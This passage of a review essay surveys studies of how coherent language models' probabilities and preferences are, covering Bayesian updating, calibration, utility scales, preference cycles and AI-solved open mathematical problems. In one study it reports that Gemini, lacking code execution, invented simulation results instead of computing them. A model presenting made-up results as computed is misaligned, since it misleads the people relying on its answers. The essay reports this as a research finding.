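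However, the stable probabilities were sometimes much less accurate than the initial ones. On the commonsense questions, asking once gave the right answer 78% of the time, but averaging over a long list without the training or the separately generated answers gave it 50% of the time. The trained model with one separately generated answer in its prompt also scored 78%. The effect on calibration was mixed. On the commonsense questions, asking once left an average gap of 0.11 between confidence and accuracy, and the best result was 0.07, from the trained model with five separately generated answers. On the science questions, the gap was 0.13 for asking once and 0.19 for the trained model with one separately generated answer.

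Kim and colleagues note that a steady average doesn't prove that the martingale property holds. Individual lists could still drift in predictable directions that cancel out across many lists.

### Larger models and biased priors

Another way to test coherence is to compare how much a model updates with how much its own probabilities require. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with short statements such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen". They measured how likely a model was to follow this statement with a remark about preferring social observers, and how likely the same remark was when the statement named Shakespeare instead. If the remark is four times as likely after Austen, then reading the remark first should raise the model's odds of Austen over Shakespeare fourfold.

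The researchers made 6,460 such comparisons, using logarithms of the ratios, and calculated the correlation between the required and actual updates. It ranged from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Across all the models, this score had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size.

Even the best of these models was far from exact. Every model's updates were too small on average, which is compatible with a high correlation. For the largest Qwen model, the slope relating actual to required updates was 0.48, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four typically multiplied them by about two. Nearly a quarter of its updates went in the wrong direction. Imran and colleagues suspect that the small updates are related to how unlikely the evidence sentences were, but they did not establish the cause.

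Experiments with coin flips can separate errors in how a model updates from errors in its starting beliefs. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested began with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models example flips improved their predictions more than stating the bias did. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, but 100 did not make them fully accurate.

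The researchers attribute most of the errors to these priors, because the models' responses to new flips were roughly Bayesian. Suppose a model starts as if it had already seen seven heads and three tails. After two heads in ten real flips, correct updating gives (7 + 2)/(10 + 10) = 0.45, while the earlier coin rule, which starts with all biases equally likely, gives 3/12 = 0.25. After 20 heads in 100 flips, the two predictions are much closer, at 0.25 and 0.21.

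The updates did depart from the standard rule in one way, by giving older evidence less weight. Gupta and colleagues used a series in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. The rule that best fitted the models' predictions multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by some number γ below 1 before adding each new flip. If γ were 0.9, a flip from ten steps ago would have about a third of the weight of the latest one. Discounting old flips makes sense when the coin's bias can change, but it wastes evidence when the bias is fixed.

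The two studies' findings on model size seem to conflict. Both tested Pythia models of different sizes. In Imran and colleagues' test, consistency with Bayes' rule rose from 0.51 in a small model to 0.68 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues found that larger models predicted coin flips no better than smaller ones, and the largest often did worse. One possible explanation is that Imran and colleagues compared each model's updates with its own probabilities, while Gupta and colleagues compared its predictions with the true frequency of heads. A larger model could be more coherent without having a better prior about coins. The tasks were also very different, though, so the choice of comparison may not explain the conflict.

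### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to teach updating by training models to imitate a program that uses Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user prefers. The user gives each of four features (departure time, duration, number of stops and price) a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and always prefers the flight with the highest weighted total. There are at most 5⁴ = 625 sets of weights, so the program can update the probability of each one and recommend the flight with the highest expected total.

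The researchers trained one copy of a model on the program's recommendations and another on the flights that users actually preferred. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined both copies, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on users' preferences. The original model's agreement was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

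Imitating the program worked better than training on users' true choices, even for predicting those choices. This is surprising because the program itself picked the user's preferred flight in only 81% of final rounds. In theory, enough training on true choices with log loss should also lead to Bayesian predictions. But in early rounds, the true choice often depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, which makes it a noisy training signal for learning how to use the evidence. The program's recommendations don't have this noise, so a model can probably learn the rule from fewer of them.

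The imitator's behaviour was Bayesian in other ways too. Reordering the earlier rounds did not significantly change its agreement with the program. When the two disagreed, the imitator gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its third.

A model could behave like this without representing any beliefs about the user, so Tsvilodub and colleagues examined its internal state. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that read information from that state, to recover the program's probabilities for each preference. The probes worked from the middle layers onwards. After four rounds, their estimates diverged from the program's probabilities by 0.25 for the imitator and 0.40 for the model trained on true answers. Treating every preference as equally likely would give a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature.

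But a network may contain information that it doesn't use, so the researchers replaced the imitator's beliefs to test whether they affected its choices. They took 500 conversations in which the program was most confident of a particular preference, such as low fares, and averaged the model's internal states. They blended this average into the model's state during new conversations. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change when the program's would and otherwise stay the same. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5 on this test. The imitator scored 0.77, and the model trained on true answers scored barely above 0.5. Injecting a random pattern of the same size changed almost nothing.

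They also fed the beliefs recovered by the probes into the program's exact rule for choosing a flight. This raised the imitator's agreement with the program by only two percentage points, to 86%, so the imitator was already using most of what the probes could recover. The other model's agreement rose by nine points, to 78%, which suggests it had learned useful beliefs about the user but often failed to act on them.

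The imitator seems to rely more on processing the whole conversation at once than on updating its beliefs after each round. The researchers tested this by blocking some of the connections through which the network looks back at earlier text. Agreement fell under both restrictions they tried, from 84% to 56% when the network could pass information only from each round to the next, and to 68% when it could combine the evidence from all rounds only at the end.

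These results show that training can put a usable approximation to Bayesian updating into a network's weights. But the evidence that the beliefs influence choices comes mainly from Gemma. Replacing beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B. The flight task is also highly structured, with a fixed set of features and an exact solution. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold for less structured tasks.

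### Coherence within and across conversations

All of these models answered without writing out any reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how much reasoning and computer code help, and began by checking whether models' stated probabilities were coherent at all. They wrote 30 sets of questions about future events, ten for each of three rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
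- A more demanding version of an event can't be more likely than a less demanding one.
- Two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B answered the questions. When each question had its own conversation, the answers broke the rule more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a non-Democrat 55%. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. A bookmaker could buy a ticket on the 70% threshold from Gemini for 0.60 and sell it one on the 75% threshold for 0.80. The first ticket pays out whenever the second does, so Gemini would lose at least 0.20.

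When the questions in a set came one after another in the same conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma failed on only one of the 30 sets. Qwen also improved markedly, even though it has no reasoning mode. Seeing its earlier answers apparently helps a model a lot. If the conversation already contains a figure of 50% for a Democrat, the model only has to subtract it from 100%.

The failures across conversations may be less serious than they look. Any difference counted as a failure, however small, and the researchers used a setting that adds some randomness to each answer, so a model might answer the same question differently each time. In one pair of supposedly equivalent questions, one asked whether courts would "block" a rule and the other whether they would "strike down" the rule, which can mean different things. But random variation is unlikely to explain gaps as large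 as the one for the Donbas, and it would still expose a system to losses if the system bet in separate conversations.

### Exact updates in invented worlds

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating on problems that the models could not have memorized. Their ProteinWorld program invents proteins, their attributes and experiments that reveal information about them. The prompt gives the starting probability of each protein and all the formulas linking proteins to experimental results. The model must work out which protein it has. The team generated five worlds, each with eight proteins and six experiments, and used every protein as the answer once, for 40 runs.

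In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. In one small example, four proteins are equally likely and the first experiment gives a reading of −1.47. Readings for Xylocorein follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, so the curve's height at −1.47 is 0.354. For Nebulase, with a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81, the height is 0.012. The other two proteins are practically ruled out, so the probability of Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967.

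With reasoning off, Gemma 4 31B assigned Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It picked the right protein and correctly ruled out two others, but its odds were about 2 to 1 when they should have been 29 to 1. With reasoning on, it wrote out the calculation and got exactly the right probabilities, 0.967 and 0.033.

The full tests showed the same pattern. Without reasoning, all five models' probabilities were far from the correct ones after only a few experiments. These errors also affected which experiments the models ran, because the procedure used their current beliefs to pick the most informative experiment. By the end, an ideal Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments assigned the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points higher than any of the models did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it stayed close to the correct probabilities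 however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of space before finishing.

Filbry and colleagues also used the game 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The correct probabilities can't be specified for every animal and question, so the researchers used the model's own judgements as the standard. Suppose the model assigns two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 if the animal is a zebra, and 0.9 and 0.9 if it is a yak. Multiplying gives 0.45 for the zebra and 0.81 for the yak, so if these were the only candidates, their probabilities should be 0.36 and 0.64. Models soon departed from this standard without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

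The hard version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer. Attributes depend on one another in complicated ways, and each experiment gives an indirect measurement of several of them. A standard solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random examples of each protein and checks how often they would produce the observed results. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on these worlds with and without the ability to run code. In an example with four proteins and two experimental results, it gave these probabilities:

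| Protein | Reference answer | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

Without code, Gemini correctly identified the need for a simulation but then made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from each protein's average attributes and wrongly ruled out two proteins, a mistake that no later evidence could correct. With code, it wrote a correct program that simulated a million examples of each protein, and its answers were close to the reference, which is itself a simulation. Across the 40 runs, using code brought Gemini's probabilities and its success at identifying proteins close to the ideal agent's.

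Unlike the models that invented results, Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and tried to approximate the answer by hand. The success with code also comes from only one model, although that model is no longer among the strongest.

### Is the updating rule in the weights?

In ProteinWorld, Gemma gave Xylocorein 0.643 in one case and 0.967 in another, with the same weights and the same information about the proteins. The difference came from the calculation it carried out before answering. This is fairly clear evidence that current models rely on direct computation for exact updating in problems of this kind, as expected by those who would leave novel cases to fresh computation.

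But that computation depends on what training put into the weights. The prompt supplied the formulas for the proteins, and the model worked out how to combine them using Bayes' rule. Gemini also identified simulation as the right method without prompting, and wrote the program. Training seems to have stored a general method and the skill to carry it out, rather than the answers to individual problems. This is a case of training producing a reusable procedure, even though a single pass through the network can't execute it accurately.

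Language models also update beliefs within a single pass, but more crudely. They usually move beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amount, as in Imran and colleagues' tests and Gemma's answers without reasoning. The flight experiments show that further training can make single-pass updating much better on a particular task. To test whether it could become general, researchers could train a model on exact answers from thousands of simple protein worlds, with reasoning switched off, then test it on worlds with differently shaped distributions. If the model remained accurate, its weights would contain something close to a general updating rule. If its accuracy collapsed while a reasoning model's did not, the single-pass rule would have the weakness sceptics predict.

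Reasoning can also be inefficient. Filbry and colleagues found that models often wrote thousands of words rechecking a correct answer, which would use a lot of compute in a long investigation with an update after every experiment. But reasoning can replace some external software. An earlier system, BED-LLM, asked a model only for simple judgements, such as whether a given animal swims, and used a separate program to combine them. On 20 Questions, three newer models did about as well by reasoning through the whole process themselves.

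The protein worlds are new only in their names and numbers. The method for solving them is in any statistics textbook, and the prompt lists every hypothesis and the probability of every result. In most unfamiliar situations, someone has to come up with the hypotheses first. A model that left out the true hypothesis could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still become confident in a false answer, as the mixture predictor for 80% and 20% coins did with a fair coin.

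Reasoning also helps less with coherence across conversations. Gemini and Gemma gave contradictory answers in separate conversations even with reasoning switched on, because each conversation began without the answers from the others. The weights alone evidently don't give a model a single consistent set of probabilities. Filbry and colleagues therefore recommend giving AI systems an explicit record of their beliefs that carries over between conversations. This should make their probabilities more consistent, but mistaken entries would carry over too unless the system checked the record against new evidence.

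## Coherent preferences over unfamiliar options

Even an AI system that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated it perfectly would need preferences among outcomes to choose consistently. In an unfamiliar situation, it might face outcomes it had never compared. The networks that learned to play two-armed bandits avoided this problem because their reward was always a number, and a bigger number was always better.

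### Cycles and what they cost

Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the agent instead prefers C to A, its preferences form a cycle, which a trader can exploit. Suppose the agent owns C and will pay 1 to exchange anything it owns for something it prefers. The trader offers B for C, then A for B, then C for A, and collects 1 each time. The agent ends up with C again, having lost 3, and the trader can start over. As with a Dutch book, the agent loses money only if someone actually offers it these trades. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that someone could drain money this way from a person who lets a language model trade for them.

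Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. When preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, one can give every option a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number.

To be coherent, an agent's preferences about a new option must fit its existing ranking, which is a demanding constraint. Suppose an agent has a strict ranking of 500 outcomes and compares a new outcome with each of them. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers, but only 501 are transitive, because the new outcome must lose to everything above its place in the ranking and beat everything below. Stored answers for all 124,750 pairs of old outcomes would not include any of the 500 new comparisons. But an agent that scored each outcome from its own description alone, and preferred the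 higher score, would always produce a transitive pattern. This scoring rule would play the same role for preferences as the coin formula does for beliefs.

### Fitting a utility scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a utility scale behind the choices of 23 language models. They showed each model many pairs from a set of 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and asked which outcome the model would prefer.

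A model may answer the same question differently each time, so they treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose every variance is 0.5, and a model picks x over y 84% of the time and y over z 69% of the time. The means of x and y must then be 1 apart, and those of y and z 0.5 apart. This puts x and z 1.5 apart, so the model should pick x over z 93% of the time. Researchers can test the scale by fitting it to some pairs and predicting the model's choices on others.

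Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. Cycles also became rarer with size, occurring in less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models' utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes, even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the next US presidential election. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

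Later work has confirmed that such scales predict choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted scales for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. The entries were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. In 8,400 comparisons, judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

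One possible explanation is that even the low-ranked outcomes were good. In three of the four areas, every outcome was a number of lives saved, so a system that cared about lives might do its best either way. But work produced after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models were not already doing their best. They were not ignoring the promised outcomes either, since work done for a clearly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached. The fitted scales therefore seem to describe how models answer questions about outcomes, and may reveal little about what influences their other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, but those questions still asked for a choice.

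### Stronger and weaker versions of an outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences hold up when the options change slightly. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 ladders. They compared every step with the same 30 alternatives, making each comparison 20 times.

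As an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it over a fixed alternative at least as often. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers the better version of an outcome to the worse one, the worse one to the alternative, and the alternative to the better one. When the researchers asked models to compare two steps of a ladder directly, the models preferred the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the seven-step curves, which track a model's chance of choosing each step over a fixed alternative, never fell. In one example on the website of the researchers' group, MINT Lab, a model's chance of choosing an outcome over saving an alligator fell at two points as the outcome improved.

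The researchers tested six models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The share of curves that never fell was:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six, and the smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. Size mattered less than reasoning. GPT-5.4-Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning. These results count against the claim that coherence grows with scale, although the models differ in training as well as size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may itself make them more coherent.

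The measure is very strict because a single small dip fails the whole curve. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 5% chance of causing a dip, only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of curves would pass. GPT-5.4-Mini's score is therefore compatible with a low failure rate at each step, and GPT-5.4's with a rate of about 9%.

It is also lenient in that a model passes if it makes the same choice at every step. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its curves were notably flat, and with reasoning only 58% of them showed a clear upward trend. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of the benefit of reasoning may come from more one-sided answers. A flat curve is coherent if the alternative is much better or much worse than everything on the ladder, but it reveals little about how the model values the steps.

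### Noise or several orderings?

Fitting one utility scale treats a model's inconsistencies as random noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that many of these inconsistencies have a pattern. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from each of four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, US cities and radioactive isotopes. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

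Such a cycle can arise from a mixture of transitive orderings. Suppose a model answers from three orderings, each a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times out of three. A trader offering the three exchanges would still collect fees, because the model would accept each one more often than not.

Chawla and colleagues' main test for noise uses a stronger condition than transitivity. If a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

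However, the condition assumes that every item is equally noisy, while Mazeika and colleagues' scale lets the noise vary between items. Suppose x has a mean of 2 and a variance of 3.9, while y and z have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1. The scale then predicts that a model will choose y over z 99% of the time but x over z only 84% of the time, which violates the condition without any cycle. Cycles such as the one with the athlete are stronger evidence against a single scale, if they persist over enough repetitions.

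A statistical model with up to five orderings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as one with a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and isotopes. But a single ordering was enough for some language models on some tasks, such as Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas. Multiple orderings can also reflect confusion about a fact rather than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in another.

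Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They asked five models, with reasoning off, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty, giving 21 pairs of principles. They used six levels of severity and two presentation orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices across the models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling repeated answers.

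In 60% of the sets, the more probable answers to the 21 comparisons fitted a single ranking. Random answers would do so only 7!/2²¹ = 0.24% of the time. But every answer had a probability of at least 0.9 in only 13% of the sets, and only 22% of the sets were compatible with a mixture of rankings. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases.

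Averaging each model's probabilities across severity levels and presentation orders hid most of this. On the averaged answers, four of the five models had a single ranking and were also compatible with a mixture. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its averaged answers despite failing it in all 12 separate sets. This may explain some of the disagreement with Chawla and colleagues, who combined answers to several versions of each question. It also suggests caution about Mazeika and colleagues' results, which combined answers from both presentation orders. Averaging is a reasonable way to estimate a stable preference from noisy answers, but it can create an ordering that the model doesn't follow in any conversation.

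### How strong is a preference?

A consistent ranking doesn't guarantee consistent strengths of preference, which matter whenever a choice involves a price or a risk. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $350. The second flight is then the better deal by $50, so the model should also answer $50 when asked directly how much that flight's price could rise before the person became indifferent between the two.

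The gap between the two methods was statistically clear in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2–13% of comparisons, the methods clearly favoured different offers. Even the best-fitting set of dollar values left typical errors of 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels. All six models failed the overall test of whether one set of values could explain their answers. The study did not test people, whose stated prices also depend on how the question is asked.

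Buchanan and Foster found a similar contrast in twelve models that chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models' preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But changing an option's position, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse, changed how strongly they favoured one of the original two. Halving the odds that a model favours an investment would reverse its usual choice if those odds were 1.5 to 1, but not if they were 10 to 1.

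### The axioms of expected utility

Transitivity and completeness are two of the four axioms that together imply that an agent maximizes expected utility. The other two concern gambles. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into two options, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.

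In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four. For continuity, they offered models a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble at some point and never switch back. For independence, they checked whether a model that preferred $30 to $20 also preferred a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, when both gambles otherwise paid $10.

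Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that did not. In a related experiment on risk, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched sharply from a certain payment to a gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the payment. Without reasoning, models' choices often barely changed with the difference in payoffs.

This is further evidence that models rely on direct computation for coherent choice, as they do for exact belief updating. But the prompts in the continuity and independence tests instructed the models to maximize their monetary gain, so the tests mainly measured whether a model could calculate an average and act on it. A model that passed them might still have inconsistent preferences about friendship or freedom, where the prompt gives no such objective. The answers also did not always follow from the reasoning. When asked to choose between $20 and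 $30, Qwen3-4B once concluded in its reasoning that it should say it was indifferent, then chose the $30.

### Which options were new?

Most of these studies provide little evidence about unfamiliar options. Mazeika et al., Zhou et al. and Chawla et al. all held out pairs of outcomes, but each outcome had already appeared in other pairs. This is unavoidable when a scale has a separate number for each outcome, because a new outcome has no number. Wasson et al. and Ford et al. checked consistency within fixed sets, and Ford et al. point out that even a model that passed their test might not be consistent about other items.

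Other tests came closer. Mazeika and colleagues, like Tak and colleagues, used gambles that combined familiar outcomes in new ways, and Buchanan and Foster varied the numbers attached to two familiar attributes. Ajayi and colleagues went furthest with everyday outcomes, since their ladders contained outcomes missing from the original set. But the new versions differed from the originals in only one respect, and the models had probably read about similar things in training. None of the studies used a kind of outcome known to be absent from a model's training.

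Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal state as it processed the outcome's description. Such a probe could assign a utility to an outcome that the model had never compared with any other. Researchers could then use that utility to predict the model's choices and check the predictions against what it chose.

Transitivity alone would be too easy a test of a learned choice procedure, because a system that always chose the alphabetically first option would have transitive preferences over every new set of distinct options. Researchers would also need a known target, so they could score whether the choices were right separately from whether they were coherent.

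Training can supply a target for a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to a chosen degree of risk aversion, and its choices matched that target closely. Suppose researchers trained a model to score investments by their return minus 0.01 times the square of their standard deviation, both in percentage points. An investment with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 would score 4, and one with a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 20 would score 8.

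The researchers could then introduce an attribute absent from this training, such as a period during which the owner cannot withdraw the money. The prompt would state that each year of delay is as bad as losing one point of return. With a five-year delay, the second investment's score would fall to 3, so the model should now prefer the first. The researchers could test more than one kind of novelty by training models on increasing numbers of attributes and withholding several others. They would also need to check each wording and presentation order separately before averaging. Finally, they would need to let the model spend a real budget, so that a cycle of preferences would use up part of it.

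Running the test with reasoning switched off would show whether training had amortized the choice procedure. If the model handled withheld attributes only with reasoning switched on, its weights would contain a method for working out preferences, but it would still have to reason through each new choice.

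## Problems and environments with no precedent in training

In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. They can't have memorized the answers in training, because nobody had solved these problems before, so open problems are a stronger test than an investment with an unfamiliar attribute. However, a system may still solve one using methods that appeared many times in its training.

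### Two open problems

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. If the grid spacing is 1/5 instead, most points have 12 neighbours at a distance of exactly 1: four in the same row or column, and eight diagonal ones because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes almost six pairs per point. Still finer grids give more, but the number per point grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

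In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the formula guarantees six pairs per point only when n reaches about 10⁵⁶, so nobody could have found the result by testing arrangements on a computer.

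The grid construction depends on how numbers of the form a + bi factorize, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this number system with more complicated ones that have richer symmetries, and used advanced results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. According to OpenAI, it was a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Researchers were testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, notes that the original paper has no human co-authors.

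The other result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about n variables that can each be true or false. The solver must decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The 1999 Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted this hypothesis.

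Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the OpenAI algorithm's running time as 2 to the power of

O(n × log log n / √(log n)).

The number multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed positive c, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

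Running the algorithm therefore can't confirm that it works. Confidence comes from the proof, which OpenAI translated into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to check that the Lean theorem states the intended result. Szeider did this and found that it does, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, will study the original proof with Ryan Williams.

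Both results required a lot of direct computation. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the core algorithm with no human input while writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. The amount of computation has varied widely for other results. For a large set of proofs released on 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. But The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of work for one agent, to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time.

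This is what one would expect if novel cases need fresh computation. But the computation would have achieved little if training hadn't given the models a good sense of what to try.

### Old tools in new places

The unit distance proof contains few new tools. OpenAI acknowledges that algebraic number theorists already knew the key ideas well, and that the surprise was their connection to plane geometry. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The number theorist Arul Shankar was more impressed and credited current models with "original ingenious ideas".

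Both descriptions can be right, because a new combination of known methods may be very hard to find. If a field has 1,000 known methods and a proof needs five of them, there are about eight trillion possible sets of five, and the model must also work out how to fit the methods together. No model could try them all, so one that finds the right set must have learned something general about which methods suit which problems, even if every method was in its training text. The small transformers also solved new combinations of their training tasks, but those combinations were much easier to find.

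The sceptical reading is that the problems were easier than they looked. Scientific American reported that, in another AI proof, the model had combined methods people had already tried and got slightly more out of them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggested that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which helps it stay unsolved. This plausibly explains some of the results, but it fits the Exponential Time Hypothesis less well, because specialists had studied that hypothesis for decades and built many other results on it.

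Successes also get more attention than failures. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts resolving 372 major open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have failed on more than 3,300. This matters less in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because reviewers and proof checkers can discard the failures.

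The P versus NP question asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow still predicts that settling it will require new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, having failed to foresee in 2022 that models would be finding proofs themselves within five years. If an AI settled the question with a truly new technique of its own, that would be strong evidence against the idea that these systems only recombine what they have read.

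### Judging research proposals

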